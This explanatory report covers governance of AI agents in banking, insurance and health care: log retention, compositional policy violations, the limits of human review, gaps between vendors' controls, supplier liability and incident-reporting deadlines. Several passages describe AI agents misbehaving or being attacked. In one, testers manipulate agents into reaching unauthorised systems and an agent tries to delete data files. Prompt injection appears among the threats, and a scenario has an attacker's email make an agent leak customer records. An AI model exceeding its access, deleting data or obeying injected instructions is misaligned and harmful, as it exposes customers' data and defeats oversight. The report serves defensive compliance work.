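Keeping every document, model request and reply is the simplest way to let an auditor reconstruct decisions later, but it exposes personal data. For the loan agent, it would put copies of passports and payslips into a log that engineers read when debugging, and an intruder who reached the log would get them all. Privacy law can also forbid it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires firms to limit personal data to what they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

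The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application, any other recorded information they used to evaluate it, and the written reasons for a refusal. They must keep these records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or longer if they learn that they are under investigation. A bank that deletes its logs after six months, the EU AI Act's minimum, could lose evidence it needs for a US refusal.

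The rule's commentary lets a lender keep only the items it entered from a written application into a computer system, provided the system decides mechanically from those items alone. This might help a lender whose system uses only extracted fields. It is less clear whether an agent that chooses its own steps decides "mechanically", and the exception would not apply if a loan officer also read the payslips.

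#### References and hashes instead of copies

Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence, rather than copies, where they can. The loan agent's log could point to a payslip in the bank's document store, which fewer people can access. Guda and colleagues' algorithm logs hashes, which are short codes calculated from a piece of data. If someone later alters the data, the hash no longer matches.

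The bank has to keep source documents such as the payslip for as long as it may need to explain the decision. If the document store deletes files after 12 months, an auditor who follows the reference in month 20 will find nothing, and the hash cannot recreate the file.

Hashing does not always conceal personal data. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities. A computer can quickly hash them all and find the match, unless the bank adds a secret value to the calculation. The labels that a redaction proxy puts in place of names and numbers also remain traceable to a person as long as the bank keeps the table linking them to the originals. If the bank deletes that table, it may no longer be able to show what a label in the log stood for.

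If a credit bureau's report reveals an applicant's marital status and the bank didn't ask for it, Regulation B lets the bank keep the report but restricts how it uses the marital status in the decision. The redaction proxy can remove the marital status before the text reaches the model, while the original report stays in the document store.

#### Corrections and deletions

Both designs use an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. This protects the evidence but makes it harder to correct errors and delete data. Fatouros and colleagues correct an error by adding an entry that refers to the original. That works well when an applicant proves that the agent misread their income, because the auditor needs both the correct figure and the one the agent used. It does not help when the bank has to erase personal data, but if that data is in a separate store, the bank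 can delete it there at the end of its retention period without altering the log.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct inaccuracies, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). A list of the principal reasons for the denial would not meet that requirement. If an AI loan agent read a whole bank statement but the bank kept only the monthly income figure, the bank could not show the customer everything the agent had used. Giving the agent only the income figure would leave the bank with much less to store, protect and disclose.

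## When every step passes its check and the workflow still breaks a rule

Each step in an AI system's workflow can meet the rule for that step while the steps together break a rule that governs the whole workflow. Kurady and colleagues call this a compositional policy violation, and an insurer that checks only the individual steps can miss it.

In a compositional violation, every component does what its designers specified. This differs from a software bug, such as two programs updating a customer's total at the same moment and losing one of the updates, where an engineer can find the fault and fix it. It also differs from an attack in which someone splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Nobody is trying to deceive the system, so a guardrail that looks for hostile instructions won't detect the violation.

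### Losses that pass the limit after the check

In one of the paper's examples, an insurer must refer any business with more than $250,000 in losses over the past five years to an underwriting manager before quoting a price. Agents process the application as documents arrive.

| Step | What the step's own check asks | Losses so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first loss report | Are the amounts and dates right? | $210,000 | Pass |
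| Decide on referral | Are the losses within $250,000? | $210,000 | Pass |
| Read a later document with a $75,000 claim | Is the claim accurate and less than five years old? | $285,000 | Pass |
| Issue the quote | No check | $285,000 | Rule broken |

The referral step correctly applied the limit to the figure it had, and the later step correctly read a valid claim. But the insurer has automatically quoted for a business with $285,000 of losses without a manager seeing the file. Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering, although nobody in the example is hiding anything.

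### Four exceptions that become one

Another example concerns who may decide a case. An insurer must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions to its underwriting guidelines. An agent flags four: an expired certificate, two locations listed under one address, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in the building's floor area.

A later step standardises the property details and treats the two locations as the same building, which leaves three exceptions. The next step matches the past loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate. Another step discards the difference in floor area as too small to matter. The final step counts one exception and does not escalate the application.

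The paper's term for this is authority creep. None of the steps that removed exceptions had the authority to decide who handles the case, but together they determined it. No single step is responsible, because removing one exception would have left three, which is still enough for escalation. The second removal takes the count below the limit, and which step that is depends on the order they run in.

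This example is less convincing than the first. Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, which has one right answer, from a judgement call, which has several reasonable ones, and count only judgement calls towards authority creep. If the two locations are one building and the loss is a duplicate, those removals are corrections, and the application never had three material exceptions. The insurer has broken its rule only if a careful underwriter could have decided at least two of the three removals the other way.

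### Missing totals and lost context

In a cumulative sum violation, no step checks the total. The paper's example is a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day each pass the first limit, but they total $270 and break the second. The broker with the $10 million credit limit needed a running total for the same reason.

In context collapse, a person reviews the case from a summary that has lost important facts. The paper describes an application with five warning signs, including pending litigation and a $180,000 loss marked "under investigation". Each agent summarises the previous agent's summary. One drops the words "under investigation", and the next drops the loss altogether. The underwriter sees only one of the five warning signs and approves an application that would have gone to referral based on the original documents.

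There is good evidence that summaries can change decisions. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge whether each of 300 sections from large US companies' quarterly reports was good, neutral or bad news for investors. When the models read a short summary instead, their verdict changed for 31.5 per cent of the sections, compared with 7.0 per cent when they reread the original. The share of facts that qualified or explained the headline figures fell from 25 per cent in the originals to 9 per cent in the summaries.

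Putting the missing qualifications back restored the original verdict in 37 per cent of the changed cases, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when the same number of other facts was added. Longer summaries did not solve the problem, but asking the summarising model to keep qualifications reduced the share of changed verdicts to 21.2 per cent. These figures come from a single round of summarising with models as the readers, so they do not show how often a chain of summaries would mislead a human underwriter.

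### Why a more accurate check does not help

Kurady and colleagues argue that no improvement in single-step checks would catch these violations. For the referral limit, the argument has three premises:

1. The rule concerns total losses at the time of the quote.
2. Each check can use only the information at its own step.
3. At no step is that information enough to tell whether the total exceeds the limit.

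It follows that even a perfectly accurate check at each step could miss the violation. Three invented applications show why:

| Application | First document | Later document | Total | Referral required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $210,000 | $75,000 | $285,000 | Yes |
| B | $210,000 | $30,000 | $240,000 | No |
| C | $100,000 | $75,000 | $175,000 | No |

A check applied only to the first document cannot distinguish A from B, and one applied only to the later document cannot distinguish A from C. The insurer would therefore have to block B or C as well to block A, however good its checks were.

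The argument's weak point is its second premise, because a check can use information from earlier steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that some existing rule-based controls keep such information and, with enough custom code, can check a limited history. In the paper's example, the running total after the later document is $285,000. If the step that reads that document had access to the total and the referral rule, an ordinary comparison would catch the problem. The argument therefore holds against checks that treat each step in isolation, but not against a policy engine that keeps a running total.

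### Could the check run last?

Kurady and colleagues accept that moving the referral check to the end, after all the documents have arrived, works for a single quantity, but they give two reasons why it is not a general solution.

Their first reason is that a final check needs the total from earlier steps and a rule that belongs to another step, so it is already a check on the whole workflow. This is mostly a point about naming, because an insurer that moved the check would have fixed the problem whatever it called the result.

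The second reason is that a workflow may limit several quantities that become final at different times. Losses are final after the documents arrive, the premium after pricing, and the amount of cover after any changes to the policy. The paper claims that no single point in the workflow is late enough to check them all. That seems too strong, since the insurer could close the file to changes, apply every rule and only then issue the quote. It would have to repeat the checks if anyone reopened the file.

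However, running a check last does not help with authority creep or context collapse. The escalation check already comes after the removals, and the underwriter already reads the file at the end. Both fail because earlier steps have changed the information they receive.

### Checking the whole trace

The paper's repair is to keep the original evidence and recalculate the important quantities from it before the insurer commits to a decision. The software must also have the complete trace, so that it can apply rules that concern several steps. What it has to do depends on the type of violation:

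| Type | Repair |
|---|---|
| Threshold laundering | Apply the existing limit again to the final total |
| Authority creep | Trace the count back to the original exceptions and the reasons for removing them |
| Cumulative sum violation | Add a check on the total |
| Context collapse | Compare the decision with the one that the original documents support |

Process analysts have long compared business records with the procedures staff should have followed, and newer systems do this for agents as they work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one called FORGE. FORGE records which messages, documents and approvals may have influenced each action, and checks that history before the action runs. For example, it can block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, even though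 the agent was allowed to read each of them.

Some rules, like Agent-C's After conditions, can't be evaluated until the work is over. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) leaves such rules for a review of the finished trace, which would be too late if the insurer had already issued the quote. The insurer can avoid this by making the referral check a condition of the quote, so that the software refuses to issue a quote if a loss document has arrived since the last check.

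### What whole-trace checks cost

The insurer has to store the original documents and a record of every step, including the exceptions that agents removed. If an agent deletes an exception instead of marking it as removed, no later check can recover it. Recalculation also delays the quote, and the delay grows with the length of the trace and the number of limits. Context collapse takes the most effort to check, because working out what the original documents support can take almost as much effort as deciding the case without automation.

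Someone also has to write the policy precisely. Even the $250,000 limit needs the policy to specify whether the five years run from the date of the loss or the date of the claim, and how to recognise one loss that appears under two claim numbers. "Material" is harder to define. If the insurer uses a language model to decide whether an exception is material, that model may make the same mistake as the agent that removed it. Palumbo and colleagues exclude errors in the written policy from FORGE's guarantee, which leaves the same gap as in the Lean-Agent Protocol.

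Incomplete records can make a trace check almost useless. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs against five general rules, including one that a payment needs an earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs and 79.2 per cent of harmless banking runs. The recordings did not include approvals, so the software treated every payment as unapproved. An insurer whose underwriters approve exceptions by phone would have the same problem.

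It is hard to say whether these costs are justified. Kurady and colleagues constructed their examples. They don't report how often such violations happen in practice, and they don't report any test of their proposed detector. Three of the four authors work for RunCtrl, a company in this market. The examples show that the problem can occur, which is enough to justify a final check on a total because that check is cheap. An insurer would want evidence from its own closed files before paying to reconstruct every decision. It could start by recalculating the losses for a few hundred past quotes and counting how many should have gone to a manager.

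### How much human reviewers catch

Many firms rely on people to catch what their software misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 74 per cent of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors of this kind, particularly when the automated checks have passed.

In the closest test, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote short computer programs. Some programs contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults (39 per cent). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one.

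They ran some check beyond the required automatic one in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often the wrong check. One program ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Similarly, an underwriter who confirms that each document is accurate could miss the referral, because catching it requires adding the losses together.

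Errors that require a reviewer to apply a definition are especially easy to miss. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82 per cent of errors in the digits but only 31 per cent of errors that broke the definitions they had been given. Deciding whether an exception is material is more like applying a definition than checking digits. Participants also flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure, so an insurer's reviewers may report fewer disagreements if each one requires extra paperwork.

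Giving reviewers the trace does not necessarily solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, showed 12 people the work of an agent that had searched the web to answer questions. Depending on the display, they recognised between 39 and 65 per cent of the wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Judging by the process in this way is a serious weakness when checking for compositional violations, because every step in them is reasonable. A redesigned display helped another group of 12 find errors faster, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

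None of these experiments tested insurance underwriters, who know their work better than most of the participants knew theirs. Evidence from lending is more encouraging. In a field experiment that Tian Lu describes in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan evaluators corrected some of an algorithm's mistakes when they could see the main factors behind its recommendation. They did best when they overruled it because the factors conflicted, but disagreeing with it too much made their decisions worse.

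Insurers can make contradictions visible in the same way. An underwriter's screen could show the recalculated losses beside the figure the referral step used, and list each removed exception with the reason for its removal. When context collapse occurs, the underwriter also needs the original documents, because no reviewer can notice a fact missing from the file.

Reviewers may still lose concentration if almost every file is correct. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests that firms occasionally insert errors and record whether reviewers find them. An insurer could add a test application that lists losses as $210,000 in one document and $75,000 in another, and count how many underwriters refer it to a manager.

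## Gaps between the products of different vendors

A check on a whole workflow works only if it covers every step. This is hard to arrange when a firm buys its AI systems and runtime controls from several vendors, because each control works only where the firm has installed it.

### Mediation and coverage

One of Saltzer and Schroeder's (1975) eight design principles for protecting information in computers is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority" (quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). They were writing about stored information, such as a shared file. An AI agent also sends payments and letters, so a bank has to apply the principle to those actions too.

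A control has mediation if every relevant action must pass through it, with no other route. Its coverage is the share of those actions that it checks:

coverage = relevant actions the control checked / all relevant actions

If a bank's agent sent 10,000 payments last month and the gateway checked them all, the gateway's coverage was 100 per cent. But the bank did not have mediation if the payment service would also have accepted a request that bypassed the gateway, such as one from an engineer's script. Coverage could then fall next month without any change to the gateway. To establish mediation, which Guda and colleagues' theorem about complete records assumes, the bank has to try the other routes and confirm that they fail.

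A vendor's dashboard is a poor guide to coverage. A gateway can count only the requests it receives, so it may report 100 per cent coverage even when others bypass it. The bank needs to get the total number of requests from another source, such as the payment service's records.

The bank should also calculate coverage separately for each type of action. If an agent looks up 9,900 balances and sends 100 payments, a control that checks only the look-ups covers 99 per cent of actions but none of the payments.

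### Two products that each check 80 per cent

If a bank buys two products that each check 80 per cent of its AI agents' actions, each product misses 200 actions out of 1,000. Their combined coverage depends on how many actions both miss.

| Which actions the products miss | Missed by both | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same 200 | 200 | 80% |
| The gaps are independent | 40 | 96% |
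| Each misses a different 200 | 0 | 100% |

In general, if the two products have coverage a and b, their combined coverage is at least the larger of a and b, and at most a + b or 100 per cent, whichever is smaller. If the gaps are independent, it is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

Two products' gaps are independent if the second is no more likely to miss the actions the first misses than any others. This assumption is often unrealistic because vendors tend to put similar products at the same connection. Toyoda and colleagues found that coverage depended on a control's placement, and that combining similar products did not close the gaps. A third product with 80 per cent coverage would raise total coverage to 99.2 per cent if all the gaps were independent, but would add nothing if it missed the same 200 actions.

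The bank can combine the two coverage figures into 96 per cent only when both products enforce the same rule. If one product screens text for prompt injection and the other enforces the payment limit, 96 per cent of actions still pass through at least one product, but the bank enforces its payment limit on only 80 per cent. If the gaps are independent, only 64 per cent of actions get both checks.

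### How actions escape several controls

#### AI inside purchased software

A bank's customer records software might gain an AI assistant in a routine update. The assistant runs on the vendor's servers, reads customers' emails and updates their records. Its requests to the model never pass through the bank's gateway, and the bank may learn about the feature from a release note.

The bank can still limit the damage by restricting which records the software may read and change. It can also require the vendor to leave new AI features off until the bank has reviewed them. But unless the vendor shares its logs, the bank will see that a record changed but not whether an employee or the assistant changed it.

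#### A separate tool for each cloud

Large banks often rent computing from several cloud providers, each with its own controls. Toyoda and colleagues describe these controls as working inside the provider's service. For example, Microsoft Foundry can apply guardrails to the tool calls of agents on its agent service. A bank that also runs an agent with another provider needs a second tool and has to enter the same rules twice.

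The two sets of rules can become inconsistent. If the compliance department lowers the payment limit from $1,000 to $500 and an engineer updates only one tool, the other will still approve payments of $900.

Limits on totals can fail even when both tools have the right rule, as with the broker that used separate controls for two exchanges. If each tool keeps its own running total, a customer's combined payments can exceed the daily limit even with 100 per cent coverage.

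#### Outside services and local models

*AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) reports on a meeting of about 50 technology executives and other specialists that FINOS hosted in London in June 2026. Participants said that employees without engineering training were bypassing the central IT department's safeguards by building their own workflows or running unvetted open models on their own machines. Their accounts do not show how common this is.

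A model running on an employee's own machine is particularly hard to detect. If a complaints handler uses one to sort letters, the model needs no connection to an outside service, so a gateway on the bank's network would receive no traffic from it to check. The bank would need software on the laptop that restricts which programs can run. Giving the complaints handler an approved tool for the job may work better than a ban, because it removes the reason to use an unapproved one.

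#### Logs that do not match

Suppose a customer disputes a $900 payment, and the bank finds these entries:

| Source | Time | Identifier | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's agent service | 15:42:06 | Run 5518 | The agent called the payment tool |
| Gateway | 10:42:07 | Session 7F3 | The gateway permitted a $900 payment |
| Payment service | 10:42:09 | Payment 88104 | The customer's account paid $900 |

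The cloud provider uses a different time zone, which is easy to correct. The bigger problem is that the three logs share no identifier. If the agent sent three payments of $900 in that minute, nobody can tell from these logs which run led to the disputed one, so the bank can't answer the customer even if all three logs are accurate.

The bank also can't calculate its coverage from these logs, because it has no reliable way to match each payment to a check. Toyoda and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by attaching an identifier to each request, which the controls copied into their records. One vendor's product used its own log format, so they wrote a translator for it and kept a pointer from each translated entry to the original line. A bank with ten products might have to maintain ten translators and update each one whenever its vendor changed the format.

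### Who answers for a supplier's failure

In the United States, the main guidance on suppliers dates from June 2023. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management* (2023), the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued it jointly to replace their separate guidance, and it covers technology providers. Under the guidance, using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance may change. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) presents recommendations from four trade groups on the future of third-party risk management.

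Participants at the London meeting told Carter and Ellison that boards were used to transferring liability through vendor agreements. Such agreements can transfer some of the cost of a failure but none of a bank's legal duties. Suppose a gateway supplier releases an update that removes a bank's payment limit, and agents wrongly pay out $3 million before anyone notices. The contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, which are $200,000. If the bank recovers nothing from the recipients, it bears at least $2.8 million of the loss. It must also find the affected customers and explain the failure to its examiner, regardless of the contract.

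Under the Bank Service Company Act, US agencies can also directly examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them itself. This gives the agencies another source of information, but the bank remains responsible for those services.

In the European Union, DORA makes the same principle binding. A financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses an outside technology supplier. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and have an exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function. A gateway that checks every payment would probably be such a service. If the supplier failed or doubled its price, the firm would need a way to switch products without leaving payments unchecked.

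DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI security company. The authorities can inspect a designated supplier, recommend changes, and fine it for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. But a bank that uses one of these suppliers still has to do its own checks.

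#### What a firm can demand

The table compares the terms a bank can seek under each regime. The last column applies them to a gateway supplier and does not come from either regime.

| Subject | United States | DORA | What a bank could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Guidance advises contract terms on access to records and on audits | Contracts must secure access to the firm's data, with audit rights for critical or important functions | An export of every decision, with the bank's case number and the version of the rules |
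| Testing | Guidance advises reviewing the supplier's controls and any independent tests | A supplier to a critical or important function must cooperate in the firm's advanced penetration tests, if the firm has to run them | Permission to send forbidden dummy requests to the live service |
| Notice | A binding rule requires prompt notice of security incidents that are likely to disrupt a service materially for four hours or more | A supplier to a critical or important function must report developments that could materially affect the service | Advance notice of changes, and immediate notice if the gateway stops enforcing its rules |

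A gateway that has stopped enforcing its rules may cause no disruption, so the supplier may not regard the failure as reportable. The contract should therefore list forwarding unchecked requests as an incident.

A supplier's own tests are not enough, because the result also depends on what the firm has connected to its agents. The Financial Stability Board's final report on AI includes a case study of a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the insurer's testers could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A guardrail vendor testing only its own product could not have discovered which files the agent could reach.

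SR 26-2 gives banks only limited help with this. It discusses how to validate vendors' products, as ICBA's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026) notes, but it excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover guardrails built on a language model.

A small bank may also lack the bargaining power to get any of these terms. The 2023 guidance acknowledges this and suggests that banks might gain leverage by negotiating together. At the London meeting, participants wanted industry forums to agree with cloud and model suppliers on who is responsible for what. A standard contract would save a small bank from negotiating alone with a much larger supplier. Until one exists, a small bank that can't get usable logs or permission to test may have to keep the product away from payments.

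### When many firms buy the same control

A firm could avoid many of these gaps by buying everything from one supplier, but if many firms choose the same one, a single fault affects them all.

Suppose 50 banks use 50 different gateways, and each gateway fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one bank has a failure on any given day, but more than a few are extremely unlikely to fail on the same day. If all 50 banks use the same gateway and its failures come from the supplier, failures occur on only one day in 1,000, but on that day all 50 banks either stop making payments or make them unchecked.

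Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a bank that considers only itself has little reason to avoid the most popular product. This is the strongest argument for having supervisors watch concentration across the industry. According to DIGIT's summary, the last of the 12 voluntary practices in the Financial Stability Board's final report covers supply chain concentration. During the consultation, the Cyber Risk Institute had argued that practices at individual institutions alone may not fully address such risks, and encouraged the Board to consider further system-wide analysis.

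On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including computers at banks and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed manual repair. The product was not a control for AI agents, but gateways and guardrails also receive frequent updates from their suppliers. A bank can reduce the risk of a similar failure by trying each update on a test agent before installing it everywhere, unless the supplier runs the gateway as a cloud service and updates every customer at once.

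Ownership of AI security companies became more concentrated in 2025. Between April and September, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI, SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, and F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI. CrowdStrike made a similar deal for Pangea, as did Check Point for Lakera. The five buyers compete with each other, and the deals are not evidence of any product's market share, so they do not show that many banks depend on one control. But if a bank deliberately chose two suppliers by using Lakera's guardrail alongside Check Point's network security, the same company now owns both products and may merge them or retire one.

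Guardrails from different vendors can also share a weakness if they send text to the same language model or run in the same cloud provider's data centre. DORA requires firms to consider, before signing a contract for a critical or important function, whether they would depend too heavily on one supplier or on several connected ones. To apply this to guardrails, a bank has to ask each vendor which model and cloud it uses.

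In FINOS's annual survey, *The State of Open Source in Financial Services* (2026), 42 per cent of respondents named supply chain attacks as a concern. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software before it reaches the customer, so a popular gateway would be an attractive target. However, the survey covers open-source software in general and does not measure how many firms share an AI control.

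Sharing a product also has advantages. When one customer finds a flaw, the supplier can fix it for everyone, and a large supplier can afford more testing than a small one. FINOS seeks a similar benefit for open-source software through the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, in which banks jointly pay for security fixes. Carter and Ellison report that early trials cost each bank between $50,000 and $100,000, compared with millions for separate contracts. A faulty shared fix would still affect every member that installed it, so members have the same reason to test updates first.

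### Comparing the remedies

Buying from a single supplier is the simplest way to fix mismatched logs and duplicate rules. The bank sets the payment limit once, and one system keeps the running total. The bank may also pay less. One participant in London complained of vendors "selling us the same tools at different costs". But one supplier's gateway still can't check an assistant that runs inside another company's software, or a model on an employee's laptop. Standardising on one gateway could therefore make a bank's logs tidier without adding much coverage.

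Common log formats offer part of the same benefit without tying the bank to one supplier. FINOS's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board describes a set of open tools for monitoring controls continuously, including OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. FINOS also wants firms to use shared terms for an agent's autonomy, the kinds of action it can take and the controls around it, so supervisors can compare evidence from different firms. It recommends recording decisions and actions instead of a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what the model did.

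There is some demand for a common format. In the FINOS survey, industry standards were the area where collaboration brought the most value, at 47 per cent, and governance was the main barrier to wider use of agents. FINOS promotes open standards, so the survey may have reached people who already favour them. A common format would also need a shared identifier to match the three entries for the disputed payment, and it could not recover actions that were never logged.

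Published coverage tests would help a bank before it buys a product. Today a vendor can advertise that its product "monitors all agent activity" without defining "all". Toyoda and colleagues propose that vendors publish which kinds of action their products check, and that testers verify this against an independent record from the operating system. Testers would also publish the exact versions they used, so others could repeat the test. The method is at an early stage, since the team's experiments tested only four of the 15 routes it had identified. Even a good result would not show that a product makes correct decisions.

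The bank therefore also needs to test its own installation. It could send 200 harmless dummy requests through its AI systems, including those inside purchased software, and look for each one in the controls' logs. If 30 appear in none of the logs, combined coverage is about 85 per cent for that mix of requests. This measures the overlap directly, so the bank does not have to assume that the gaps are independent. The test cannot include systems that the bank does not know about, so the bank also needs an inventory of its AI systems. Banks could then compare results through anonymous benchmarking of the kind that participants in London asked for.

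Of these remedies, only overlapping layers can stop an action that another control has missed. The second control should work at a different position from the first, because a duplicate would probably miss the same actions. It should also have a different owner and, if it uses a language model, a different model, so that one supplier's fault does not disable both.

Extra layers make the service less reliable, however. If two controls both fail closed, and each is available 99.9 per cent of the time, payments can go through only when both are working:

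0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

Adding a second control raises the time without payments from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5 if the two controls' outages are independent. It may also produce more false alarms and slow down each request.

Most banks should start with the inventory and a shared identifier, because without them nobody can tell where a second control is needed. A second control is then worth its cost for actions the bank cannot easily reverse, such as paying new payees or deleting customer records. One control is usually enough for balance look-ups.

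## Gaps between industries and jurisdictions

A vendor can sell the same AI agent to a bank, a health insurer and a hospital, but each customer answers to different authorities for what the agent does. Settings that comply with one customer's rules can therefore violate another's.

### One agent in three industries

Suppose an AI agent looks up records, reads documents and drafts letters. It works on loan applications at a bank, claims at an insurer and referrals at a hospital, all in the United States.

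The main federal law on health data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. According to *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (2025), it covers health care providers, health insurers and their business associates (suppliers that handle patient data for them). It does not normally cover banks or car insurers.

| | Bank | Health insurer | Hospital |
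|---|---|---|---|
| What it must record | Its reasons for refusing a loan | Activity in systems that hold health information | Activity in systems that hold health information |
| Who must be able to intervene | No federal rule names anyone for a loan agent | In California, a qualified clinician must decide denials on medical grounds | HIPAA names nobody who must be able to stop an agent |
| What it must report | Serious disruption, to its federal regulator | Exposure of health information, to the people affected and the US health department | The same as the insurer |

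A bank's log has to contain enough information to explain a decision, while a hospital's has to show who looked at a patient's record, even if nothing followed. If an AI agent opens a celebrity's file and does nothing with it, a log that records only decisions would not include the access.

The data that should be redacted also differs by industry. US credit law generally forbids lenders from basing decisions on an applicant's sex, so a bank may set its redaction proxy to remove that information. A hospital agent that checks doses may need the patient's sex and age, so the same redaction rules could make its advice dangerous.

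Industries differ most in what should happen when a control fails. A bank can usually hold payments for an hour while its policy engine is down, but if a failed control at a hospital blocks patient records, a doctor may not learn of an allergy in time. HIPAA requires a procedure for obtaining necessary health information in an emergency. A hospital that buys a product that fails closed therefore has to build a way around it and log everyone who uses it.

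### Nine agents and the HIPAA Security Rule

HIPAA's Security Rule, which protects electronic health information, is decades older than AI agents. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies the rule to nine agents at a company whose subsidiaries supply hospital networks. The paper maps six threats to the rule's provisions and proposes controls for those threats.

| Threat | HIPAA provisions | Proposed control |
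|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords and keys | Access controls | A separate program holds the keys, so the agent never has them |
| Misuse of system commands | Access controls and management of access rights | A sandbox |
| Data sent to outsiders | Security of transmissions | A list of permitted network addresses for each agent |
| Prompt injection | Access controls and security training | Labels that mark outside text as untrusted |
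| Excessive access to databases | Audit controls | Limits on rows and columns, and a record of queries |
| Inconsistent settings across machines | Regular evaluation | An agent that audits the others |

The rule's access controls fit AI agents well because they allow access only to authorised people "or software programs". Under the Safeguards Rule, by contrast, it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as an authorised user.

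Other links are weaker. The training provision concerns a firm's workforce, and teaching employees about suspicious emails does not stop an agent from following the instructions in one. The link between database access and audit controls is also incomplete, because a log can record that an agent retrieved 10,000 patients' records but cannot prevent it. The paper mentions limits on rows and columns but does not include them in the four layers of its design, which are the sandbox, the key-holding program, the address list and the text labels.

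An audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems, including 12 keys in one agent's settings file and another file that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed all four that day but left several less serious ones open. Six of the nine machines had no problem above low severity.

These results do not test the four layers, because the audit examined the older machines. The abstract describes the layers as deployed, but a later section calls them the target of a migration. The paper reports 90 days of progressive hardening, although the dates it gives for three generations of machines run only from 3 February to 9 March. It matches its defences to attacks from an earlier study of similar agents but does not report that anyone repeated those attacks.

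The auditing agent creates its own risk because it could log in to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the company's fleet. Maiti restricted its permissions and recorded its activity in logs it could not alter, but acknowledges that this does not remove the risk. Ordinary scanning software could do much of the same work without reading text that might contain hostile instructions.

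### One leak and five deadlines

Suppose a group owns a state-chartered bank in New York, a health insurer licensed there and a bank in Ireland. All three use the same agent, which also handles payments for the banks. At 09:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027, an attacker's email makes the agent send out the records of 1,000 customers from each company.

At 14:00 the security team confirms the leak and stops the agent. At 20:00 the Irish bank classifies the incident as major under DORA. At 14:00 on Tuesday the New York bank determines that the shutdown has seriously disrupted its payments, and both it and the insurer determine that they have an incident to report to the state.

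| Rule | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notice | The Irish bank to its financial supervisor | Classification as major: 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware | Monday, midnight |
| US bank rule | The New York bank to its federal regulator | The bank's determination that it has a reportable incident: 36 hours | Thursday, 02:00 |
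| EU data protection law | The Irish bank to the data protection authority | Awareness of the breach: 72 hours | Thursday, 14:00 |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation | The New York bank and the insurer to the state's Department of Financial Services | Their determination that a reportable incident has occurred: 72 hours | Friday, 14:00 |
| HIPAA | The insurer to affected customers and the US health department | Discovery of the breach: no unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days | 30 April |

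The deadlines start from different events, so ranking the rules by number of hours would give the wrong order. DORA also requires an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

The 36-hour rule is narrower than it seems. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, summarises it as a duty to tell regulators of a serious breach, but the rule covers incidents that materially disrupt a bank's operations or are reasonably likely to. A leak that leaves every service running may not qualify. In this case, the trigger was probably the bank's own stop switch, because stopping the agent stopped payments. (Older guidance still expects a bank to tell its federal regulator as soon as possible when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.)

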